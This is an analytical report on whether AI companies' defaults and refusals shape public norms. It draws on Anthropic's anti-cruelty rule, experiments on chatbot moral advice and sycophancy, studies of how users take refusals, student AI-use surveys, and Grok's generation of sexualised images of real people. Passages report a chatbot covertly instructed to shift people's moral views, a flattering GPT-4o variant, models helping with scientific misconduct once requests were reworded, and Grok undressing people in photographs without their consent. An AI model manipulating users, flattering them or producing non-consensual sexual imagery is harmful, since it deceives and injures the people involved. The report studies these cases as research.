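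Enforcement is light. Since August 2025 some Claude models have been able to end a conversation as a last resort, after attempts to redirect the user have failed, and Anthropic says ending the chat will remain its main response to abuse. The user can then start another chat (EconoTimes, *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, 2026). Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows it to suspend or close an account for any violation, but Anthropic did not threaten to do so for cruelty in its announcement. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) says that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends a chat.

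The rule also covers people who use Claude inside another company's product, but Anthropic describes Claude's ability to end conversations only for its own chatbot and its programming tool, Claude Code. Someone who torments a shop's Claude-based customer-service assistant may be breaking a rule they have never heard of, and may face no consequences.

Much of the press treated the rule as a joke or a mistake. The A.V. Club headlined its article *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported warnings that the rule encourages people to treat machines as if they had human feelings. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had attacked the thinking behind the rule in an essay a month earlier. In Goa's summary, he argued that Anthropic trains Claude to behave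 as though it might be conscious, so the resulting behaviour is no evidence that it is. If Microsoft followed his view, it would be unlikely to copy the rule.

Others defended the rule without supposing that Claude can suffer. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, worries about humanising software but recalls Immanuel Kant's argument that cruelty to animals dulls the compassion we owe to people. The same might hold for cruelty to a machine. An executive at an AI services firm similarly told a news agency that the systems reflect what people put into them, and that this was reason enough for the change. If the rule spreads, it may be for a reason other than Anthropic's own. Anthropic built the ability to end conversations as part of its research into whether models have welfare, and says it does not know whether they do.

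Some people objected to cruelty towards AI before Anthropic's rule existed. In late September 2026 a project called the AI Torture Chamber drew wide attention online. Its makers altered the internal workings of freely downloadable models so that they produced expressions of extreme distress. On 29 September, according to SmarterArticles, a post on X urged people to report the project en masse to GitHub, which hosted it. GitHub told the *Independent* that it had not removed the project, though other outlets described a temporary removal. The *Independent* also reported that GitHub had added a content warning. The models came from Alibaba and other developers, so Anthropic's rule would not have covered them.

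This was a small test of whether others would take up a default, as the middle position requires. Some users were ready to hold others to a norm against tormenting AI, and the platform they appealed to took a half-measure. Lawmakers seem less receptive. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. These laws do not prevent a ban on cruelty to AI, but they suggest that legislators there would be reluctant to pass one.

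### What the position predicts, and what would refute it

The obvious objection to this position is that it can fit any outcome. If a developer's rule becomes a norm, the position's supporters can always find some rival, user group or law that took it up. If the rule fades, they can say that too few did. The NSFNET and face recognition cases above are open to this objection, since they seem like good examples partly because their outcomes are already known.

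The claim that a rule becomes a norm only when users defend it is true by definition if "defend" just means disapproving of breaches, because that disapproval is what makes the rule a norm. The claim has content only if uptake means something researchers can observe separately from opinion, such as forums adopting the rule for themselves, complaints to other companies, or customers leaving a product that breaks it. The complaints from Usenet readers in 1994 would count as uptake, unlike a survey respondent's dislike of spam.

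The view that defaults matter only when rivals, users or law take them up makes predictions that could fail. Suppose a pollster finds in late 2026 that 20% of adults think it wrong to torment a chatbot for fun, both among people who use Claude and among people who use something else. Three years later, no large rival has a rule like Anthropic's, no forum or platform has adopted one, and no law mentions the subject. The view predicts that the two groups will still give much the same answer. If disapproval had instead risen to 45% among Claude's users, including those who had since switched to another product, and to only 25% among everyone else, one company's rule would have changed people's judgement and the view would be wrong. Even if kinder people tend to choose Claude, that would not explain a gap that opened after 2026.

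The position could also fail in the opposite way. Suppose that by 2029 four of the five most popular chatbots forbid cruelty and moderators enforce similar rules, yet disapproval is still at 20%. Uptake would then have had no effect. If disapproval instead rose just as fast in countries where no popular chatbot had such a rule, the second position, that people work out their norms for themselves, would be the likelier explanation. For any of these tests to be fair, researchers would have to decide beforehand how many rivals count as enough. Otherwise the tests would have the same weakness as the one-third rule for states.

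Anthropic's ban on political campaigning offers a rough test of the middle position, which would expect the rule to loosen because several of Anthropic's largest rivals did not share it in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that since 12 November campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude to target voters personally. Goa, however, lists election targeting among the rules that the same update tightened, so Anthropic may have redrawn the ban more than loosened it.

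Camera glasses may provide a better test. If this position is right and Meta releases glasses that can name strangers, people should get used to them fastest where no law forbids the feature, and disapproval should last longer in places like Illinois, where the law requires consent. If people in Illinois became as relaxed about the glasses as people in neighbouring Indiana, the law would have kept the product off the market without preserving the norm against it.

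## Do people learn what is acceptable from an AI's answers and refusals?

If people learn norms from a product's defaults, then an assistant's answers and refusals should change what its users think is right. Researchers have tested this several times for moral advice, where the assistant states a view, but they have studied refusals mostly by asking whether users liked them.

### Moral advice from chatbots

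*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. In May 2023, the researchers asked 1,269 people whether pushing is right. Each participant first read a question to ChatGPT and its answer, which recommended either pushing or not pushing. For some participants the researchers cut the reasons from the answer, and for some they attributed it to a "moral advisor" and removed every mention of AI.

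| Source of the advice | Thought pushing right after advice to push | Thought pushing right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The two recommendations produced gaps of 43 to 59 percentage points, and removing the reasons made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people in a dilemma want a way out and will take almost any advice that offers one. An assistant apparently doesn't need much moral authority to have this effect, since participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority below the "moral advisor's".

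The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people. Most people in other surveys think pushing is wrong, so the advice to push probably accounted for most of the effect. The researchers also dropped anyone who misremembered the advice or its source, which may have inflated the effect a little. Participants answered within minutes, about a situation they are unlikely ever to face.

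Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. They recruited 53 young people through the University of Hong Kong and had them rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does the job badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept the conversation neutral. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above five and for strictness when it was below.

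Among the 47 participants who came back two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings below five, which only 26 people had given, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the neutral scenarios barely moved. The reported effects are large, at 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations immediately and 1.0 to just over 2 after two weeks. The follow-up ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversation, though Teng and colleagues take the larger figures as a sign that the effect grew. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably did not notice the attempt to change their ratings.

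The persuading chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole shift. The neutral scenarios can't settle this, because they mixed high and low ratings (the average was about 5.4) and opposite drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. The conversations also had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Since norms show in how people treat offenders, this is a reason for caution about concluding that the chatbot changed norms.

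In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic experiment on group pressure. They had 165 people in Russia answer 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and spoke after four of them. Others heard a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, which answered either with or without a sentence or two of reasoning. A control group heard nobody. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what most participants were likely to think. The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did, and 0.8 standard deviations more than the AI that gave none.

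The measure is hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues scored conformity as the distance from "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance meaning more conformity, but they took those predicted answers from the control group. If that description is accurate, a low score means that someone agreed with people who had heard nothing, which is the opposite of conforming. They may have meant the distance from the scripted answers. Until that is clear, the experiment is weak evidence that reasons matter, and Krügel and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that reasons did not matter.

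A flattering tone is closer to an ordinary default than a hidden instruction to persuade is, because users who never ask for a different tone get it. Earlier experiments found that people who discuss a quarrel with a flattering chatbot become less willing to make up. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning helps. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no label and others saw one of three banners. The mildest said only that the chatbot was AI, and the stronger two warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.

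The stronger banners reduced participants' trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how right participants thought they were (a drop of 0.08 to 0.09) or whether they intended to repair the relationship. A small benefit remains possible, because the margin of error on how right participants thought they were reached 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. Every participant talked to the flattering version, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the flattery itself. Still, it suggests that users can discount a chatbot's opinion of them and still be influenced by it.

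### Judging an act and judging the use of AI for it

These four experiments recorded participants' own judgements. A norm also depends on what people think others approve of, and someone can change their own judgement without changing that belief.

Economists can measure what people consider socially acceptable by paying them to guess the most common answer. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) used this method in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, with representative samples of 1,153 people in Britain and 1,505 in the United States. The British participants considered someone who has £10 and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. They rated how socially appropriate each of the 11 possible splits was, on a scale that the researchers coded from −1 to 1. For half of the participants, the person had handed the decision to a language model.

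Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits lower when an AI had made them, including the equal split, by about 0.2. The Americans considered a version in which the recipient can reject the offer, leaving both sides with nothing. They thought it more acceptable to reject an AI's offer than a person's, although the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money. They did not object to an AI rejecting an offer.

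So people applied the same standard of fairness to the AI and still rated it lower for making the decision. A developer's default might change what people think of using AI for a task without changing what they think of the task itself. If a survey's only question is whether an AI-written condolence letter is acceptable, its results would not separate these two opinions.

### How users take a refusal

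Users mostly dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their question and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Users were more forgiving when the request was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

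Answers that raised an ethical concern but then did the task won 38% of the time, slightly more than ordinary answers. Perhaps users don't much mind a moral remark if the AI still does what they asked. The comparison is rough, because the questions that prompt such remarks differ from those that get ordinary answers. Choosing the more useful answer also doesn't show whether the user thought the request was acceptable.

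Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closer to testing whether people learn what is acceptable from refusals. They asked 480 Americans to put questions to a chatbot while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes either for a coffee-table book or to offend people. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full help. Participants preferred full help even when the imagined motive was malicious, and the motive had a negligible effect on their reactions. The type of reply also predicted what they considered ethically appropriate, after controlling for the motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude that model behaviour shapes users' ethical judgements.

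That conclusion goes further than the measure allows. The question was about how well the model had handled the ethics of the request, not whether participants had changed their minds about the request itself. People also tend to approve of how a request was handled when they get what they want. Participants answered immediately after each reply, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in role.

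People interpret refusals differently, judging by interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support. The researchers surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user took a refusal as a moral verdict and felt ashamed. Another called flat refusals "corporate" and saw them as messages from the company that had little to do with her. A third felt betrayed at first but later decided that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe". A fourth thought the chatbot had simply made a mistake when it told him to see a doctor, because he had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age.

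These interpretations of a refusal should affect norms differently. Someone who feels judged may conclude that other people would judge them too, while someone who sees the refusal as a legal precaution or a malfunction learns only about the product. Six interviews can't show how common each interpretation is, and people in distress may take a refusal more personally than someone who wants a leaflet.

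The wording of refusals probably matters too, and it has changed quickly. Li and colleagues classed 92% of GPT-4o's refusals as giving no reason, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024 and in at most 4% by early 2026. Findings about how people reacted to the older, apologetic style may not hold for the newer one, and Li and colleagues did not test users' reactions.

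Users don't seem to take a refusal as a sign of good judgement. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 answers each, some correct, some false and some refusals for lack of information. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Occasional refusals did not make them trust the other answers more. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5 when two of the 18 answers were refusals, but made no significant difference when four were. These refusals had no moral content, so the result bears only indirectly on norms, but it suggests that explanations lose their effect on people who meet refusals often.

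Some users switch models after a refusal. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees moved to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, and Zheng and colleagues found that flat refusals made people less willing to use a model again. Neither study measured how many people switch. Wording also affects how often models refuse. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), eight models refused 52% of requests for help with misconduct, but 88% when researchers reworded them as questions about whether the act was acceptable. A scientist who asks for help may therefore get it from a model that would have objected if asked for its opinion.

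### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured what people think others approve of after an AI refuses them. Research on norms about AI use has tended to vary what other people do instead. In *Would I regret being different?* (2025), for example, participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and saw whether their colleagues or their boss relied on AI.

The experiments on advice can't fill this gap, because ordinary refusals differ from persuasion. Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever the participant already thought, while a refusal is usually short and often matches what most people believe about the request. Advice also answers a question about right and wrong, whereas a refusal states what the product will not do and leaves users to work out the moral for themselves, often while annoyed. But Krügel and colleagues found that a bare recommendation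 worked as well as a reasoned one, so even short refusals may influence what users think is acceptable. Few people have a firm view on the dilemma in that study, and refusals may likewise have the most influence when requests are unfamiliar.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would first find a few uses of AI on which opinion is divided, such as writing a campaign leaflet, a condolence letter or a job reference. They would then give a free assistant to a large group of adults for a month and randomly assign each person to one of five versions:

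- It does the task.
- It refuses without giving a reason.
- It refuses and cites company policy.
- It refuses and says that the request is wrong.
- It says that it lacks the feature.

The last version causes the same inconvenience as the moral refusal but has no moral message, so comparing the two would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the inconvenience. The researchers would have to assign the tasks, because otherwise only people who already approved of a use would ask for it.

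Six weeks after the assistant was removed, a polling firm would ask participants, without mentioning it, what they thought of a neighbour who had used a different AI product to write a condolence letter, and of one who had paid a person to write it. The firm would also ask how many people do such things and how most people would rate them, paying for correct guesses about the ratings as Niszczota and Antoniou did. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026), a pilot with 29 participants, asked people in groups of AI agents similar questions about what others do and what others approve of.

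About 400 people finishing the study with each version of the assistant would be enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points in approval. A five-point gap would take roughly four times as many. The pollsters would need to follow up with everyone, including people who gave up on the assistant in the first week. Otherwise, the groups using the refusing versions would be left with the most patient users, or with those who already agreed with the refusals.

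Suppose that six weeks later, 50% of the people the assistant had helped and 50% of those told that the feature was missing approved of the neighbour's AI-written letter, but only 38% of those told that the request was wrong did. Being told by one assistant that the request was wrong would then have changed what people accept outside the product. If all five groups gave the same answer, people would be getting their norms on these uses from somewhere else, at least over a month. People who hold the middle position, that defaults matter only when others take them up, would expect little change among scattered individuals. They would want a second experiment that assigned each workplace to a single version, so that colleagues who had met the same refusal could talk about it.

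## Does widespread use turn into approval? Evidence from schools, universities and the public

By default, ChatGPT and its rivals will explain photosynthesis to a pupil or write the whole essay, whichever the pupil asks for. Few of the developers in Klyman's 2024 survey banned plagiarism by name. Nobody has run the month-long experiment described above, but students have lived with this permissive default since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and pollsters have asked many of them how they use chatbots and which uses they think are acceptable.

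### Tutoring modes and school bans

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each added a tutoring mode, in which the chatbot asks questions and offers hints instead of giving the answer. Ordinary answering stayed the default. Students had to turn on OpenAI's version, study mode, and could turn it off mid-conversation. Defaults usually have a strong effect on uptake, so many more students would probably use a tutoring mode if it were the default, though those who just wanted a finished essay would still turn it off.

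Schools and universities wrote their own rules, and some changed them more than once. Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in December 2022. New York City schools did the same in January 2023 but lifted the block that May. Education Week reported that both districts announced new restrictions on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

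British universities, by contrast, mostly chose not to ban AI tools. Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Novelty to Normalisation* how Ulster University in Northern Ireland declined to prohibit the tools in its 2023 guidance, then required students to declare any use when they hand in work. By 2024 the Quality Assurance Agency, which advises British universities on standards, considered blanket bans ineffective and unenforceable.

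### British universities

Gerard and colleagues surveyed students and staff at Ulster each February from 2024 to 2026, asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the change in the average rating over the two years. A dash marks a change too small to distinguish from chance.

| Statement | Students | PhD researchers | Teaching staff | Other staff |
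|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am familiar with ChatGPT or similar tools | +0.28 | – | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| I have experience using them | +0.39 | +0.58 | +0.75 | +0.87 |
| AI is part of my teaching (students) or my own work (others) | +0.59 | +0.49 | +0.82 | +0.86 |
| Students' use of AI for coursework is prevalent | +0.48 | – | +0.62 | +0.47 |
| AI text tools could benefit students | – | – | – | – |
| Using them to complete coursework is inconsistent with integrity policies | – | – | – | – |
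| Students should be restricted from using AI for coursework | +0.25 | −0.50 | – | – |

Experience with AI rose in every group, but the ratings that come closest to measuring approval hardly changed. Students became less convinced that AI has value in education (down 0.26) and that people in education use it for good and helpful reasons (down 0.20). In every year, almost nobody in any group trusted AI to mark assignments.

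For the bottom row, students' support for restrictions rose according to the results section but fell according to the discussion section. A rise is more likely, since students' opinion of AI's value fell. Either way, the average stayed near the neutral point. Only the PhD researchers clearly became more permissive, and there were just 60 or so of them each year.

Each wave was a fresh sample, although people could take part again, so the survey can't show whether any individual changed their mind. The dashes for teaching staff are weak evidence that nothing changed, because only 35 staff answered in 2025. The student results are more reliable, with at least 400 answers a year. The statement about integrity policies measures what people think the rules are, not whether they respect them.

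*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. In the poll, 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work, compared with 89% a year earlier and just over half two years earlier. The poll also asked students directly which uses they consider acceptable.

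| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it (2024, 2025, 2026) | Consider it acceptable (2024, 2025, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Having it explain concepts | 36%, 58%, 61% | 66%, 63%, 58% |
| Generating text, then editing it | 13%, 25%, 25% | 17%, 25%, 23% |
| Generating text, then editing it with a digital tool | 5%, 18%, 17% | 7%, 21%, 22% |
| Putting AI text straight into the work | 3%, 8%, 12% | 3%, 6%, 15% |

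In 2024, nearly twice as many students approved of using AI to explain concepts as had tried it. Use then caught up, and approval slipped. Approval of the other study aids also fell between 2025 and 2026, from 57% to 50% for summarising an article and from 50% to 43% for structuring one's thoughts, while use barely changed. The 2026 poll offered a longer list of options, which may have led students to tick fewer of the old ones. But the question about what students had done gained the same two options, and its figures did not drop.

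Opinion of AI-written text moved the other way. Only a small minority of students would paste it straight into their work, but approval of doing so has risen fivefold in two years as use has grown. The jump from 6% to 15% in the last year is too large to be chance in polls of about a thousand people. This rise is the best evidence in any of these surveys that people come to accept a use as it spreads. The share who thought none of the listed uses acceptable also fell, from 15% in 2024 to 4% in 2026.

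Universities may have caused part of that change. Stephenson and Armstrong expect that many students are now required or encouraged to use AI in assessments, and 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. A student whose lecturer sets an AI exercise has good reason to answer "acceptable", whatever the chatbot's defaults. The earlier jump, from 2024 to 2025, is harder to trust because a different firm carried out the 2024 poll.

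Most students still disapprove of handing in AI-written text, and the objection to submitting work one didn't write predates ChatGPT. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, a law in England made it a crime to sell essays to students.

### Where PhD researchers draw the line

Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, found that PhD students felt very differently about using AI to write a research article and using it to summarise one. A chatbot will do either just as readily, which suggests that people don't take their standards from what a product will do. They analysed answers from 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine who took part in a *Nature* survey in May and June 2025.

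| Research task | Comfortable using AI | Uncomfortable using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising literature | 52% | 31% |
| Tracking literature | 43% | 35% |
| Designing experiments | 30% | 45% |
| Collecting and analysing data | 29% | 50% |
| Writing a research article | 31% | 50% |

Angelini and Lyrvall then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 44% of the sample, was fairly comfortable with AI for reading the literature but much less so for writing, analysis or experiments. Another 34% were uncomfortable with nearly all of these uses, 16% were comfortable with nearly all of them, and the remaining 7% mostly answered "don't know". However, 53% of the students used AI in their research daily or weekly, and only 16% never used it. Many must therefore be using it regularly while feeling uneasy about some of its uses.

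Frequent users were consistently less likely to be uncomfortable, which could be because use makes people comfortable or because comfortable people use AI more. Students in the first two years of a PhD, who had access to AI tools from the start, did not differ detectably from those further on. This is slight evidence against the idea that people come to accept a default by growing up with it, though the two groups' experience differed by only a couple of years.

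The question was about comfort, which is not the same as approval. A student may be uncomfortable letting AI analyse data because it makes mistakes, without thinking the practice is wrong. The sample was also self-selected, so the percentages may not hold for PhD students in general.

### American schools

Pew asked American teenagers the same questions in the autumns of 2023 and 2024. Use of ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled, from 13% of all teenagers to 26%. Among those who had heard of ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center (2025), approval hardly changed:

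| Using ChatGPT for | Acceptable, 2023 | Acceptable, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researching new topics | 69% | 68% |
| Solving maths problems | 39% | 37% |
| Writing essays | 20% | 23% |

The share of all teenagers who accepted using ChatGPT to write essays grew from 14% to 18%, and the share who rejected it grew from 38% to 42%. The same poll could therefore support a claim of either rising approval or rising disapproval. Both shares grew because more teenagers had heard of ChatGPT and so had an opinion.

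Teenagers who knew ChatGPT well did approve of it more. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* found that 79% of those who had heard a lot about it accepted using it for research, compared with 61% of those who had heard a little. This is consistent with overall approval staying flat, because the well-informed grew only from about a third to two-fifths of those who had heard of ChatGPT. Even if familiarity caused the whole 18-point gap, that growth would have raised overall approval by about one point. The poll's margin of error was above three points, so one year was too short to test whether familiarity raises approval.

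*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork by autumn 2025. That figure covers all chatbots, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. This time Pew asked parents which uses were acceptable, and 58% were fine with their own child using chatbots for help with schoolwork. It asked teenagers what they thought others did, and 59% believed that students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, the share was 76%. So cheating with AI is close to being a descriptive norm in many schools, whether or not pupils still condemn it.

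Surveys by the research organisation RAND found that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026, *More Students Use AI for Homework*). According to *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, a summary by California's school boards association (CSBA), 45% of students told RAND that getting direct answers was cheating. Most saw nothing dishonest in using AI to understand an assignment (80%), brainstorm (72%) or look up facts (67%).

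Over ten months of 2025, the share of pupils who thought that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%. Girls were more worried than boys (75% against 59%) but used AI just as much. People can think a habit is harmful without feeling that it breaks a norm, as many do with eating badly. But the rising worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that pupils assume a chatbot's help is good for them because the chatbot provides it.

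The worry also has some basis. Angelini and Lyrvall cite a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school pupils practised maths with AI. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse once they had to work without it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely prevented this loss.

Many pupils are unlikely to be taking their standards from school rules, because they don't know of any. About a third of middle and high school students in the RAND survey reported a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, and K-12 Dive adds that 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permitted it. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), which reports a national survey, also found that teenagers rarely receive safety guidelines for AI. With so little guidance, there was unusually little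 to counter a permissive default.

### Approval of AI in decisions about people

Outside education, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) compared Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT's release in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. They put the same questions to about 1,500 adults in January and February 2022 and again in July and August 2023. By the second survey, 45% had tried ChatGPT. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers had risen from 23.87% to 30.09%, and "definitely acceptable" had fallen from 13.07% to 10.47%. The share of answers preferring that only humans make the decisions in question had risen from 18% to 26%.

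Some of the first increase came from people who already disapproved and now did so more strongly. The total share who disapproved, including those who chose the milder answer "rather unacceptable", rose from 47% to 52%.

The survey asked whether it would be acceptable for an AI system to make the decision in seven cases: detecting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, deciding on a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. None of these uses was a chatbot. Before answering, people read a definition of AI whose examples included voice assistants, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but nothing that writes text. Someone could happily use ChatGPT for recipes and still answer "not acceptable at all" for prisoner release.

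The results therefore can't show that people disapproved of the uses that chatbots allow by default. They do bear on whether getting used to chatbots makes people more accepting of AI in general, which didn't happen in Switzerland during those 17 months. Swiss news coverage of AI also tripled, so people may have been reacting to what they read rather than to using AI. Baumann and colleagues had no comparison country that missed the boom, so they can't separate the effect of news coverage from the effect of use, and they describe the boom only as associated with the fall in acceptance.

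Opinion also shifted unevenly. Acceptance stayed fairly stable among university graduates, while less educated people became more critical. Acceptance fell among women for five of the seven uses, and among men only for loans. A national average can hide one group getting used to AI while another turns against it.

### Does other people's use make a difference?

If a default spreads a practice, people will notice others doing it, and this may change their attitudes even if the product itself doesn't. *Would I regret being different?*, the consulting-firm experiment mentioned earlier, tested part of this with 245 people in Britain. Each imagined being a new employee who had seen others rely either on an AI tool or on a senior analyst. After learning which of the two the employee chose, and that the client was unhappy with the resulting report, they rated the employee's regret from 1 to 5.

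Regret averaged 4.3 when the employee had used AI in a firm where people normally asked an analyst, and 3.9 in a firm where AI was the usual choice. It averaged about 3.2 when the employee had asked an analyst, so a norm of using AI reduced the extra regret but did not remove it. It made little difference whether the norm came from colleagues or from the boss.

People who imagined asking an analyst felt about as bad when AI was the usual choice (an average of 3.3) as when analysts were (3.2). In this experiment, other people's use of AI made using it easier to excuse but did not make avoiding it embarrassing. Many of those who had imagined going against the AI norm blamed the analyst for the bad report, which is harder to do with a chatbot. The Chinese painters were under stronger pressure, because their clients might ask why they had not used AI.

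Participants in the experiment were told only what others did, not what others approved of, and the experiment measured a private feeling about one imagined failure. It is therefore better evidence of how a descriptive norm works than of how an injunctive one begins. In the British undergraduate poll, only 14% said that other students' use made them more likely to use AI, compared with 47% who wanted better work and 45% who wanted to save time. The true influence of other students is probably greater, because people often underestimate how much others influence them.

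### What longer records could settle

Use has followed the permissive default in every group these surveys tracked, but approval mostly has not. Pupils and students accepted some kinds of AI help before most of them had tried it, and have since grown a little warier of it. The exception is AI-written text in British coursework, where approval has grown with use, though only among a small minority. Even there, nobody can yet say whether the chatbots or the universities' own rules caused the increase, because nearly every student has access to a product with the same default.

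Following the same pupils for several years would help show whether use comes before approval. Suppose two 13-year-olds both think it wrong to hand in an AI-written essay, and only one starts using a chatbot for homework. If use leads to approval, that pupil should be more tolerant than the other by 15. Repeated polls of different people, like those at Ulster, can't detect this, since pupils who already approve may be the ones who take up AI.

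A developer could test this more cleanly by making its tutoring mode the default for pupils in some countries and not others. If the default teaches pupils what is acceptable, those who always began in tutoring mode should come to think worse of a classmate who asks a chatbot for the finished essay, even if the classmate uses a rival product.

Researchers could use the New York and Los Angeles restrictions to test what shapes pupils' views of AI homework, without help from developers. New York's ban stops applying when pupils move from middle school to high school at about 14, while the chatbots they use at home keep answering as before. The Los Angeles moratorium covers pupils before and after that move. If New York pupils became markedly more accepting of AI homework in their first year of high school and Los Angeles pupils did not, the school's rule would be shaping their judgement more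 than the chatbot's default. If opinion shifted equally in both cities, growing older would be the likelier cause. Pollsters would have to start surveying pupils soon, because a moratorium may not last.

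## Does a shared refusal survive a developer that breaks it? Sexualised images of real people

Most large developers had built their image generators to decline requests to undress the person in a photograph. From late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, edited photographs this way on request and in public. This case can show what happens when developers refuse something for years and one of them stops. The school surveys can't, because chatbots have been willing to write pupils' essays since 2022.

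Nudification tools, which make clothed people look naked in images, already existed. In June 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, which did this to photographs of women, and withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, saying the world was not ready for it. Imitators carried on through small websites and apps. The large developers' refusals had never stopped the practice, but they had kept it off products that ordinary people used every day.

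### What users could ask Grok to do

In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" to Grok's own website that let users make adult content, including full nudity. During December, users on X, where Grok has a public account, increasingly asked it to undress people, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates Grok's new photo-editing feature to 29 December. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph with a short, plain request, such as to put the woman in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. AI Forensics stresses that users did not have to get round any safeguard.

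On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, *New York Times*, 2026). One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

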